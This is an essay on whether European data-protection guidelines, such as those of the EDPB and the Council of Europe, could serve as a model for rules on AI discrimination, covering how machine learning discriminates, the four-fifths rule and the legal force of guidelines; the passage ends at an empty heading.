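# European data-protection guidelines as a model for rules on AI discrimination

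## Data-protection law, its regulators and discrimination by AI

Data-protection law governs what companies, public bodies and other organisations may do with information about people. The main European texts use broad terms, requiring organisations, for instance, to process personal data "fairly" and keep them no longer than is "necessary". Regulators publish guidelines that explain how they interpret the law and what they expect in particular situations, such as a shop with security cameras or a bank that scores loan applicants by computer. These guidelines do not amend the law. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) suggested that new law on discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) could work in the same way, with general rules in statutes and the details in guidelines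 that are easier to amend.

### The two laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. As an EU regulation, it binds organisations without the need for a national statute. It covers companies and public bodies, though a separate directive deals with the police. "Personal data" means any information about an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

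The other law is a treaty from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. The Council's states opened Convention 108 for signature on 28 January 1981, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), and in 2018 they agreed a protocol that rewrites most of it. The revised text is the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018). The treaty binds states, so it affects companies only through national law. Each party must put the provisions into its own legislation, for both the public and the private sector, by the time it ratifies. Countries outside Europe can also join, and Argentina ratified the protocol in April 2023.

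The modernised Convention is not yet in force. The governments had hoped it would enter into force within three years of opening for signature in October 2018. At first the protocol needed the consent of every party to the old Convention, but after five years the threshold fell to 38 ratifications under Article 37 of the protocol, reproduced in the Dutch government's gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2018). Moldova became the 34th state to ratify on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). The Council of Europe's monthly list of signatures and ratifications, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows no further ratifications of the protocol in its June, September, October or November issues, so the total still appears to be four short of the threshold.

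Ratification has also slowed. According to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, nine states ratified between April and November 2023, none in 2024, two in 2025 and only Moldova in the first half of 2026. Until the protocol takes effect, the 1981 Convention continues to bind its parties, although states may declare that they will apply the new text among themselves before then.

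Both laws rest on much the same principles. Take a bank that decides on loans:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the bank needs a legal basis for using an applicant's data, such as consent, must use them fairly, and must tell the applicant what it does with them.
- Purpose limitation: the bank collects the data for a purpose that it states in advance, and may not turn them to an incompatible one later.
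- Data minimisation: it collects only what it needs in order to assess the loan.
- Accuracy: it keeps the data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: it does not keep them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.
- Security: it protects them against loss, leaks and unauthorised use.
- Accountability: it answers for all of this and must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

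The GDPR sets out these principles in Article 5, while the modernised Convention spreads them over Articles 5, 7, 8 and 10. The Convention adds a general requirement that processing reflect "a fair balance between all interests concerned" at every stage. It also requires extra safeguards for sensitive data, such as data that reveal ethnic origin or health, and names discrimination as a risk that these safeguards must address. Data-protection law was therefore already concerned with discrimination before anyone proposed it as a model for rules on AI.

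The principles do not specify how many days is too long to keep data, or how much data is too much. Thomas Helbing's *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a law-firm commentary, puts the maximum fine for breaching them at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and adds that the principles' generality raises questions of legal certainty. A company that faces such a fine for unfairness has good reason to want to know what the regulator considers unfair.

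### The regulators

Every country under these laws has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that investigates complaints and can impose sanctions. The modernised Convention forbids these authorities from seeking or accepting instructions. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that, under the GDPR, they can enter an organisation's premises, audit its use of data and demand access to its systems.

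The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the EU's national authorities together. Article 68 of the EU's regulation makes it an EU body with its own legal personality. Its members are the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Authorities from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part without a vote. The French authority, CNIL, lists the Board's tasks in *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)*. They include issuing formal opinions, guidelines, and binding decisions where national authorities disagree about a case. The national authorities handle day-to-day enforcement.

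Until 25 May 2018, the Article 29 Working Party did the corresponding work. It was named after the article that created it in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. According to *Article 29 Working Party*, a page by the American privacy organisation EPIC, it was an advisory body that could make recommendations on its own initiative. The Working Party wrote guidelines on the GDPR before the regulation applied, and the EDPB endorsed them at its first meeting. Some GDPR guidance therefore bears the Working Party's name and a document number that begins with WP. The EDPB has since replaced some of these texts, including the guidelines on consent, according to the EDPB's *Legacy*.

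The Consultative Committee drafts guidance on data protection for the Council of Europe. Its members represent the states that are parties to Convention 108, though the current chair, Beatriz de Anchorena, heads Argentina's data protection authority. Once the protocol amending the convention is in force, the committee will become the Convention Committee, which may give an opinion on any question about the treaty's interpretation and will review whether the parties comply.

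### How an AI system comes to discriminate

Much of today's AI is machine learning. Developers give a computer many past examples instead of writing out rules, and the computer finds patterns for predicting new cases. For a spam filter, people label messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which phrases and senders are associated with spam. The same method can rank job applicants or predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on a 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes six ways in which machine learning can lead to discrimination.

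An AI system can discriminate because of what it is designed to predict. An employer who wants a system to find "good" employees has to define "good" as something measurable, and might choose punctuality. Suppose that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work. Traffic jams and late trains will then make them late more often, and the system will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

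The labels on the past examples may record prejudice. In the 1980s, a medical school in the United Kingdom received many more applications than it had places, and developed a computer program to help sort them. The program was based on the school's admission files from earlier years, when staff had chosen whom to admit. It discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, because the staff had apparently done so. The *British Medical Journal* wrote at the time that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Some thirty years later, Amazon reportedly had the same problem with a system for screening job applicants. The system had learned from historical data to prefer men, and the company stopped using it.

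A sample can mislead even when every label in it is correct. If the police stop people from one ethnic group more often, their records will contain more offences by that group, and a system that uses those records will predict more crime by its members. If the police then send officers where the system predicts crime, those officers will record more crime there, and the new records can lead the police to send still more. People can also be missing from the data. Boston used a smartphone app, Street Bump, to collect reports of damaged roads from volunteers' phones as they drove. The app will register fewer potholes where fewer people own smartphones, so poor neighbourhoods risk getting fewer repairs. Boston aims to correct for this.

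Developers must also choose which facts about a person the system uses, since it cannot use them all. An employer might include whether an applicant attended a famous and expensive university. If few members of some ethnic groups attend such universities, that choice excludes many applicants from those groups, regardless of ability.

Proxies are harder to deal with. A proxy is data that stands in for other data, as a postcode may stand in for ethnic origin. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, a bank trains a system on twenty years of loans, without any data on skin colour. The system links postcode F-67075 to frequent defaults, and the bank refuses credit to people who live there. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the bank has in effect refused that group. Deleting data on ethnicity does not prevent this. The bank could prevent it by also deleting all data that correlates with ethnicity,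 but much of that data is relevant to whether a person will repay. Barocas and Selbst conclude that the only sure way to avoid such disadvantage is to accept less accurate decisions overall.

Finally, an organisation can discriminate on purpose and use a proxy as cover. The American retailer Target reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to predict which customers were pregnant, and used the predictions for advertising. An employer could use a similar prediction to reject pregnant applicants, which would be harder for an outsider to detect than an open refusal.

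The medical school example carries more weight than the late employee and the postcode, because its program discriminated against real applicants and the other two are illustrations. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, an introduction for law students by Živković and Ducato, covers the same six ways with largely the same illustrations, but it relies on the 2018 study for them, so it is not independent evidence of how often each one occurs. The examples also do not prove that computers discriminate more than people do, since the bias at the medical school began with the staff.

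### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law forbids only some differences in treatment. The Racial Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) defines discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, and other EU directives use similar definitions for characteristics such as sex. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated worse, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person in a similar position is, was or would be treated. For example, a landlord who turns away all Roma applicants discriminates directly.

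Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is lawful, however, if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary".

The European Court of Human Rights draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination mainly by states. *Biao v. Denmark*, a Grand Chamber judgment of May 2016, concerned a Danish rule on family reunification that favoured people who had been citizens for at least 28 years. The court described direct discrimination as a difference in the treatment of people in "analogous, or relevantly similar, situations" on the basis of "an identifiable characteristic".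 A general measure in neutral terms may also discriminate if it has "disproportionately prejudicial effects" on a group, even if nobody intended them. The state can defend the measure by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

An American case shows how the definition of indirect discrimination would apply to an automated decision. Princeton Review, a company that sells online tutoring, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same service depending on where the customer lived. Journalists at ProPublica found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to be offered the higher prices, regardless of income. The company probably did not intend this, and may only have been testing what customers in each area would pay. The European definition does not require intent. The customer's area is the neutral criterion, the difference in likelihood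 is evidence of a particular disadvantage, and the company would have to justify its prices as "appropriate and necessary". This is a proportionality test that depends on all the circumstances, and it is as broad as any standard in the GDPR.

ProPublica could calculate that figure because it compared prices across many areas, whereas a customer sees only one price. Similarly, a woman whose loan application is automatically refused on a bank's website does not learn the reason. Without access to other applicants' results, she also cannot tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men. Knowing that a computer made the decision would not help her much. Someone who is never shown a job advertisement is in an even worse position, because they have no refusal to complain about. Even specialists can have trouble identifying the cause of unequal treatment. One group of researchers created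 simulated internet users and found that Google showed the supposed men more advertisements from a coaching agency promising large salaries than it showed the supposed women. They could not establish whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or other users' behaviour caused the difference.

A court will normally want evidence of a difference between groups, often statistics, and the organisation that runs the system holds the figures. Although both non-discrimination law and data-protection law have gaps, data-protection law can help here. It requires organisations to publish some information about how they use personal data and, for many AI systems that make decisions about people, to assess the risks beforehand, including the risk of discrimination. Few customers read privacy notices, but journalists and regulators may. A data protection authority can also demand access to systems that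 customers never see. In 2017 the Dutch authority found that Facebook had let advertisers select audiences by sensitive characteristics, including sexual preferences. According to the authority, Facebook then changed its practices to make this impossible.

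## The argument for combining broad laws with specific guidelines

The suggestion takes up only about two pages of the 2018 study, in a chapter on improving regulation. Zuiderveen Borgesius does not number the steps, but his argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology, markets and society change quickly, while a statute or treaty may take years or even decades to adopt.
2. Legislatures should therefore write statutes in broad and reasonably technology-neutral terms, so that they need not change them for every new technology.
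3. Broad provisions are hard to apply in practice.
4. Regulators can help by adopting guidelines with more specific and concrete requirements.
5. Regulators can amend guidelines faster than legislatures can amend statutes, and should evaluate them regularly.
6. Data-protection law already works partly in this way.
7. If legislatures adopt new law on AI discrimination, they should therefore perhaps let regulators add guidelines, subject to democratic legitimacy and sufficient checks and balances.

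The "perhaps" is his own, and he offers the chapter as a starting point for discussion. In a footnote, he says he does not present data-protection law as a best practice, because there is "plenty to criticise" in it. In his argument, data-protection law therefore shows only that regulators can maintain a system of this kind for decades, not how well it works.

He counts more than 250 guidelines that the EDPB and the Article 29 Working Party had adopted since 1995. He seems to use "guidelines" loosely. Of his three examples, only the one on automated decisions has "Guidelines" in its title, according to the bibliography in the Council of Europe's edition of the study. The other two, on video surveillance (2004) and the workplace (2017), are "Opinions". The count also does not show whether organisations understood or followed the documents.

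Zuiderveen Borgesius also wants legislatures to consider new rules for AI sector by sector. A chess computer does not carry the risks of a system that predicts crime. Even among systems that make decisions about people, different principles matter in different sectors, such as the presumption of innocence in criminal law, freedom of contract in consumer sales, and the pooling of risk in insurance. For each sector, he would ask which rules already apply and why, what risks AI brings, and whether AI undermines the purpose of those rules.

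Data-protection law is an awkward model for sector-specific rules, because the same provisions cover hospitals, shops and ministries. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, calls this an "omnibus approach" and sees many advantages in it, but recommends sector-specific rules for AI. The two ideas are compatible if the statute is general and each guideline deals with one sector. Legislatures could instead pass a separate statute for each sector, but that would require many statutes, and the slowness of legislation is one reason to use guidelines.

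### Statutes that outlast a technology

The modernised Convention 108, still not in force after eight years, is good evidence that lawmaking is slow. But slow lawmaking is a problem only where existing law no longer works, and discrimination law may stay useful for longer than most. Charlotte Burrows (2026) makes this case for the United States in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the federal law against discrimination at work. She argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still supplies the right test for any tool that screens job applicants, which is whether the tool measures what the job requires. The European definition of indirect discrimination also still works, because the words "provision, criterion or practice" cover both a credit score calculated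 by a computer and a minimum height for police officers.

Burrows treats the old law as one of the few tools available until Congress deals fully with the risks of AI. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example of what older statutes miss, in which an online shop finds that people who use a certain web browser will pay more, and raises its prices for them. He knows of no shop that does this, but most non-discrimination statutes would not prevent it, because a browser is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnic origin. A guideline would not help these customers, since a regulator cannot add to a statute's list of protected characteristics by interpreting it. The example supports a new statute, and guidelines would be useful only after it is passed.

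The long debate about technology neutrality concerns how to write such a statute. Bert-Jaap Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined the idea as one of several slogans that policymakers repeat about information technology, and separated its possible meanings. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, likewise found that its supporters use the term in different senses. It can mean that the law regulates effects regardless of the tool, so that the same prohibition applies to a loan officer and a computer, that the law does not favour one technology over another, or simply that the wording will last.

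These aims can conflict. A duty to explain every refusal of credit would apply to all lenders in the same words, but it would be easy to meet with a ten-question scorecard and very hard with a machine-learning model that combines thousands of variables. Zuiderveen Borgesius mainly wants wording that lasts. Koops's own answer was "a mixed approach of abstract and concrete rules that are periodically evaluated", which the 2018 study quotes with approval.

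Legislatures eventually have to update even broadly worded laws. The EU replaced its 1995 Data Protection Directive after 21 years, and the Council of Europe rewrote its 1981 treaty after 37, which are long intervals by the standards of the technology industry. The 1995 directive was still in force when smartphones and social networks arrived, and it applied to them without being amended to mention them.

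### What it costs to apply a broad law

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) used economics to analyse when lawmakers should settle the details of a law in advance. With a rule, the lawmaker decides what the law requires before people act, whereas with a standard, a court or other adjudicator decides afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to find the right limit. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply must work out what they require, and an adjudicator must do so again in a dispute.

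The choice therefore depends on how often people will use the law. If a specific rule costs *C* more to write than a broad one and saves *s* each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than *C/s* times. In an invented example, a guideline on credit scoring that costs a regulator €500,000 to prepare and saves each lender €2,000 in legal advice pays for itself once 250 lenders have used it. If lenders change their methods so fast that the regulator must redo the work every two years, each new version needs 250 lenders to pay for itself.

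Fast-moving technology is a reason to keep details out of the statute, but it also makes detailed guidelines less worth the effort of writing, because they go out of date sooner. Guidelines make most sense for practices that many organisations share and that change slowly, such as security cameras in shops, and less sense for a technique that a few companies use and may soon drop.

Kaplow also expects people to comply more often when they can find out cheaply what the law requires. This matters most for small firms. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares a law that requires a certain component with one that only requires a certain result. Any company can understand the first, but a small company may not know which technology would satisfy the second. Some regulations therefore give examples of technologies that qualify, and a guideline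 can likewise give examples of what a term like "necessary" covers.

Courts could supply the details instead, one judgment at a time, but only if people bring cases. A customer who cannot see how a bank treated other applicants rarely has a case to bring. The 1995 data-protection directive already had a provision on automated decisions, but according to Zuiderveen Borgesius hardly anyone applied it in practice. Case law did little to clarify the provision over two decades.

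### A bank with unequal approval rates

Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a bank for a loan. A computer approves 60 applicants from the first group and 45 from the second. Its data does not include anyone's ethnic origin. The bank's lawyer has to advise whether the difference in approvals is indirect discrimination.

The lawyer must first decide whether the system puts the second group at a "particular disadvantage", but the definition in the Racial Equality Directive contains no percentage. The gap is 15 points, and if the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a hundred. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the lawyer must still decide whether 15 points is enough. The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on the figure used, since members of the second group are 25% less likely to get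 a loan and 37.5% more likely to be refused one. The bank may argue that the fair comparison is between people with similar incomes, among whom the gap might shrink to five points or vanish.

If there is a particular disadvantage, the bank can still justify it. Avoiding loans that people will not repay is a legitimate aim. The system must also be "appropriate and necessary", so the lawyer needs to know whether a less harmful system would do. Perhaps another model would approve 52 people from the second group and lose the bank slightly more money in defaults. Two competent judges could differ on how much more loss proportionality requires the bank to accept. The bank also knows its own costs better than any regulator and has an interest in overstating them. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls the resulting standards "rather open-ended", and the lawyer cannot honestly promise the bank either outcome.

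### The four-fifths rule

On 25 August 1978, American regulators set a numerical threshold for a similar problem. Four federal bodies issued common guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures, published as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. They contain the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) reproduces. An employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group and divides each share by the highest one. The agencies will generally regard a result below 0.80, but not one above it, as evidence of "adverse impact".

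The rule covers employment, not credit, but the same calculation works for the bank. The bank approved 45% of the second group and 60% of the first, a ratio of 0.75, so the system fails. If the bank had approved 50 people from the second group, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the system would have passed. With 48 approvals, the ratio would have been exactly four-fifths, which the rule's wording does not cover.

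This gives much more certainty, because the bank can run the calculation before it puts the system into use, and a regulator can run the same calculation on every bank. The guidelines also make clear which figures an organisation must have, by telling employers to keep records of how their procedures affect each group. If an employer has no such data and employs fewer people from a group than would be expected from the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact. This partly solves the problem that the organisation, not the applicant, holds the evidence.

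An employer with a failing score may still have acted lawfully. Under the same guidelines in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, a procedure with adverse impact is discrimination "unless justified". The score measures only adverse impact, so lawyers must still argue about whether the procedure is justified.

Even there, the number can mislead. Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) explains that rules in general decide cases without a close look at their details, so they cover some conduct they shouldn't and miss some they should. With 20 applicants from each group, 12 approvals against 9 gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails, though chance could easily explain a difference of three people. One more approval in the second group raises the ratio to 0.83, which passes. With 1,000 applicants from each group, 600 approvals against 500 also gives 0.83 and passes, though chance would almost never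 produce that gap.

The ratio is also the same whatever the reasons for refusal. It stays at 0.75 whether the bank refused people because they could not afford the loan or because of a postcode that has nothing to do with repayment. A good overall ratio can also hide a harmful criterion. Suppose the bank first rejects applicants by postcode, which leaves 90 people from the first group and 60 from the second, and its staff then approve 60 from the first group and 50 from the second. The overall ratio is 0.83, while the ratio for the postcode step alone is 0.67. Under the guidelines, the agencies will not usually examine the separate steps of a process that passes as a whole.

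Sunstein also warns that clear edges help people to evade a rule. The bank could improve its score in several ways without lending to one more person from the second group:

| What the bank does | First group approved | Second group approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Refuses four more people from the first group | 56 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.804 |
| Attracts 20 hopeless applications from the first group | 60 of 120 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
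| Discourages 25 weak applicants from the second group | 60 of 100 | 45 of 75 | 1.00 |

These outcomes are arithmetically possible, but they are not reports of what employers have done. Refusing four people because of their ethnic origin would itself be direct discrimination.

The agencies foresaw part of this. Under their guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruitment made the pool of minority or female applicants atypical. An employer with too few applicants can also look at the procedure's results over a longer period or elsewhere.

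Sunstein recommends something similar, letting officials and citizens relax a rule where it is too rigid. Each exception makes the rule fairer but removes some of the certainty that the number was meant to provide. The rule becomes a presumption, which is still more useful to the bank's lawyer than the words "particular disadvantage" alone. Experts also disagree about whether equal approval rates are the right measure of fairness.

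### Who changes the guidelines

The American guidelines offer little support for the idea that regulators keep such texts up to date. The 2010 edition of the federal code lists one amendment to the section with the four-fifths rule, from December 1981. According to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the guidelines were still in the code in June 2026, although the law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC plans to propose rescinding them. They have lasted more than twice as long as the EU's 1995 directive, which was a statute.

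The agencies did supplement the old guidelines with newer, more specific texts. They issued a set of questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, to "clarify and interpret, but not to modify" the guidelines. In May 2023 the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how the employment part of the 1964 Act may apply to hiring tools that use AI. Neither text required Congress to pass a law. The result looks much like what Zuiderveen Borgesius proposes, a broad statute with more detailed documents below it.

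The agency issued the 2023 document on its chair's approval. This is much quicker than passing a statute, but it also shows why he insists on democratic legitimacy. Statistical expertise alone cannot settle whether a bank may approve applicants from one group at three-quarters of the rate of another, because the answer depends partly on how much inequality a society will accept. European data protection authorities are a difficult case because their independence protects them from ministers who want a lenient reading of the law but also puts them further from voters.

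Zuiderveen Borgesius states the condition in one sentence and does not specify which checks would be enough. He also mentions co-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules under some degree of public control. This would bring in technical knowledge, but it would also give a say to the companies the rules are supposed to restrain. In 2020 he warned that purely voluntary codes are often vague and typically lack enforcement. A parliament could instead put "particular disadvantage" in the statute, leave the percentage to the regulator, and require the regulator to publish a draft with its reasons and invite objections before the number takes effect.

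## What legal force a guideline has and who may write one

If a parliament leaves the percentage to a regulator, the regulator might use a guideline to ask banks to justify any approval ratio below 0.80. A bank with a ratio of 0.75 would not break the law by missing that number, because only the statute is law. Most banks would probably still treat 0.80 as the limit. Critics of guidelines object mainly that a text without binding force changes what companies do.

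### Guidelines and other legal texts

Several kinds of text can add detail to a European law. They differ in who adopts them and whom they bind:

| Text | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, such as the GDPR | European Parliament and Council | Everyone it covers |
| Delegated act | European Commission, within limits set by a statute | Everyone it covers |
| EDPB guideline | EDPB | Nobody |
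| EDPB opinion (Article 64 GDPR) | EDPB | Nobody, though an authority that ignores one may face a binding decision |
| EDPB binding decision (Article 65) | EDPB | The national authorities in the dispute |
| Code of conduct (Article 40) | A trade association writes it and a data protection authority approves it | Organisations that sign up |
| Committee of Ministers recommendation | Governments of the Council of Europe's member states | Nobody |

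The obvious alternative to a guideline is a delegated act, which is binding law that the Commission can change without a new statute. The GDPR allows delegated acts only on the icons used in privacy notices and the requirements for certification schemes, and the European Parliament or the Council can block them. The EU treaties also confine delegated acts to the "non-essential" parts of a statute. A numerical threshold for discrimination might not qualify, because it determines how much inequality is lawful. A regulator could put the same number in a guideline without risking a veto.

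The EDPB issues opinions in response to particular requests. A national authority must ask for one before it takes certain decisions, such as approving a code of conduct that covers several countries. An authority can also ask about any question that matters in more than one country. The resulting opinion reads much like a guideline but has more weight, because if an authority does not follow it, another authority or the Commission can ask the EDPB to decide the matter under Article 65.

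A binding decision can change the result of a case considerably. In December 2018 the Irish authority began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. Two years later it sent a draft decision to the other authorities, and several objected. The EDPB settled the dispute in July 2021 by telling the Irish authority to find additional infringements, treat more of the data as personal and raise the fines (Pingen, 2026, *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*). The Irish authority did so in August and fined WhatsApp a total of €225 million.

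### How the EDPB writes a guideline

Article 70 of the GDPR allows the EDPB to examine any question about how the regulation applies and to issue guidelines on it. The EDPB can do so on its own initiative or at the request of one of its members or the Commission. The article also lists subjects on which the EDPB is to issue guidelines, including decisions based on profiling, data breaches and the setting of fines.

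Staff of the national authorities write the draft in an expert subgroup, usually with one or a few authorities in the lead. The draft then goes to a plenary meeting, where each member has one vote and a simple majority is enough to adopt it. In most cases the EDPB publishes this first version for comment, revises it and votes again on the final one. Article 70 requires consultation only "where appropriate", but if the EDPB consults, it must publish the results. It must also send its guidelines to the Commission, but neither the Commission nor the European Parliament has to approve them.

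The guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, went through these stages. The EDPB adopted the first version on 11 September 2025 and took comments from 12 September to 31 October. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB lists what it changed afterwards:

- It added a footnote in response to complaints that it read the GDPR's article on automated decisions too broadly.
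- It rewrote an example of manipulative web design that risked covering designs that do not deceive anyone.
- It accepted that a platform may have a legal basis outside the Digital Services Act for storing a child's age or age range.
- It made clear that platforms should not profile users, for the purpose of recommendations, while they use a version that works without profiling.

The EDPB rejected other suggestions, but the changes it made were substantive, and the process took far less time than adopting a statute.

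### How the Council of Europe writes its texts

The Consultative Committee has no duty to consult like the one in Article 70. Its bureau, a small group that the committee elects, drafts the guidelines between plenary meetings, often with an outside expert's help. The national representatives then discuss and adopt the text in plenary. Observers, including privacy organisations and business groups, can attend and comment. The guidelines do not bind the states or the companies in them.

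A Committee of Ministers recommendation has more political weight because governments adopt it themselves. A committee of experts writes the draft, and for data protection this has often been the Consultative Committee. The Council of Europe's Statute requires a unanimous vote of the governments that take part, but since 1994 governments have informally agreed not to insist on this. The Committee of Ministers may ask governments what they have done about a recommendation, but it cannot make them act on it.

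The 2021 primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* calls such non-binding texts "flexible, adaptable, and quick to implement". A text can still take time when dozens of governments have to agree on it. The primer also warns that guidelines, codes and labels for companies should not replace states' own obligations.

Recommendations can still influence judges. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the police could keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. The court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, and it cited Committee of Ministers recommendations to help interpret what the convention requires for data protection.

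### What a guideline binds in practice

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1989 on how national courts must treat EU recommendations. Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The Commission had recommended that member states use a longer European list. The Court held that the recommendation gave him no rights he could enforce, but that national judges must take recommendations into consideration, above all when these help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU law.

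The Court of Justice of the European Union later applied the rule to guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The same reasoning should cover the EDPB, whose guidelines also supplement a binding law. But a judge can take a guideline into consideration and then decide it is wrong. In the bank example, a court could find a ratio of 0.75 lawful and a ratio of 0.85 unlawful. A bank that had relied on the guideline would then lose its case, though it could ask for a lower fine.

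Regulators have more reason than judges to follow a guideline, although the GDPR does not expressly require them to. European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines are formally stronger, because national banking regulators must "make every effort" to comply with them and have two months to report whether they comply or explain why not. Article 70 of the GDPR contains nothing similar.

A data protection authority is under pressure to follow a guideline because it sits on the board that adopted it and may have helped to write it. If the authority departs from the guideline in a case that affects several countries, other authorities can object, and the dispute then goes to the same board for a binding decision. EU case law also discourages inconsistency. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), on the Commission's guidelines for competition fines, the Court of Justice held that an institution limits its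 own discretion by publishing such rules. It may depart from them in a particular case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment.

Fear of a fine is the main pressure on companies to follow a guideline. To challenge a guideline it considers wrong, a company will often have to depart from it, wait for the regulator to act and then appeal. A cautious lawyer will usually advise against this, even if the company would probably win. Small firms have less money for such a case, so they are likely to follow even a doubtful guideline.

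### Two readings that did not survive in court

Article 6 of the GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs them for a "legitimate interest" and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The Dutch data protection authority interpreted this term strictly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CJEU Commercial interest may be considered necessary for controller's legitimate interest* traces the dispute to the authority's 2019 guidance, which excluded purely commercial interests.

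The authority applied this reading to the Dutch lawn tennis association, the KNLTB, and fined it €525,000. In 2018 the association had sold members' data to two sponsors, a sports shop and a provider of lotteries and casino games. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission criticised the authority's interpretation in 2020, and a court ruled against the authority in 2022.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024) rejected the Dutch reading. A commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, and, as Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024) stresses, no statute has to mention it. But passing on the data must also be strictly necessary, and the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members beforehand. Sharing the data with sponsors could therefore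 still be unlawful, even though the association was right about the guidance.

This text came from one national authority, not the EDPB, and the Commission's criticism suggests it was unusually strict. *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data* (Li, 2024) reports that the EDPB published new guidelines on legitimate interests within days of the judgment. The regulators responded quickly once the Court had ruled, but the dispute had lasted about five years.

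The other case, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), concerned pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes to which Deloitte had no key. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled against the Supervisor.

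In September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The Court held that opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, and that the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data. The Supervisor therefore won on the duty to inform, but it lost a broader argument because the Court also ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the organisation that receives them. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025) calls this a "relative approach", because the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

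A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* notes that the EDPB had instead taken the Supervisor's position in several drafts that were then, or had recently been, out for consultation, most notably its guidelines on pseudonymisation. The point matters to a company that trains a credit model on coded records from a bank, because the GDPR may not apply to the records it receives. Publishing a draft first was useful here because the judgment came before the EDPB had settled on a final text.

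We cannot infer from two defeats how often regulators misread the law, because companies choose to challenge the readings they expect to overturn. The Court also sometimes favours the broader reading, as it did in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Still, a company that follows a guideline is relying on a regulator's prediction of what the Court will decide, and that prediction may be too broad or too narrow.

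### Who can challenge a guideline

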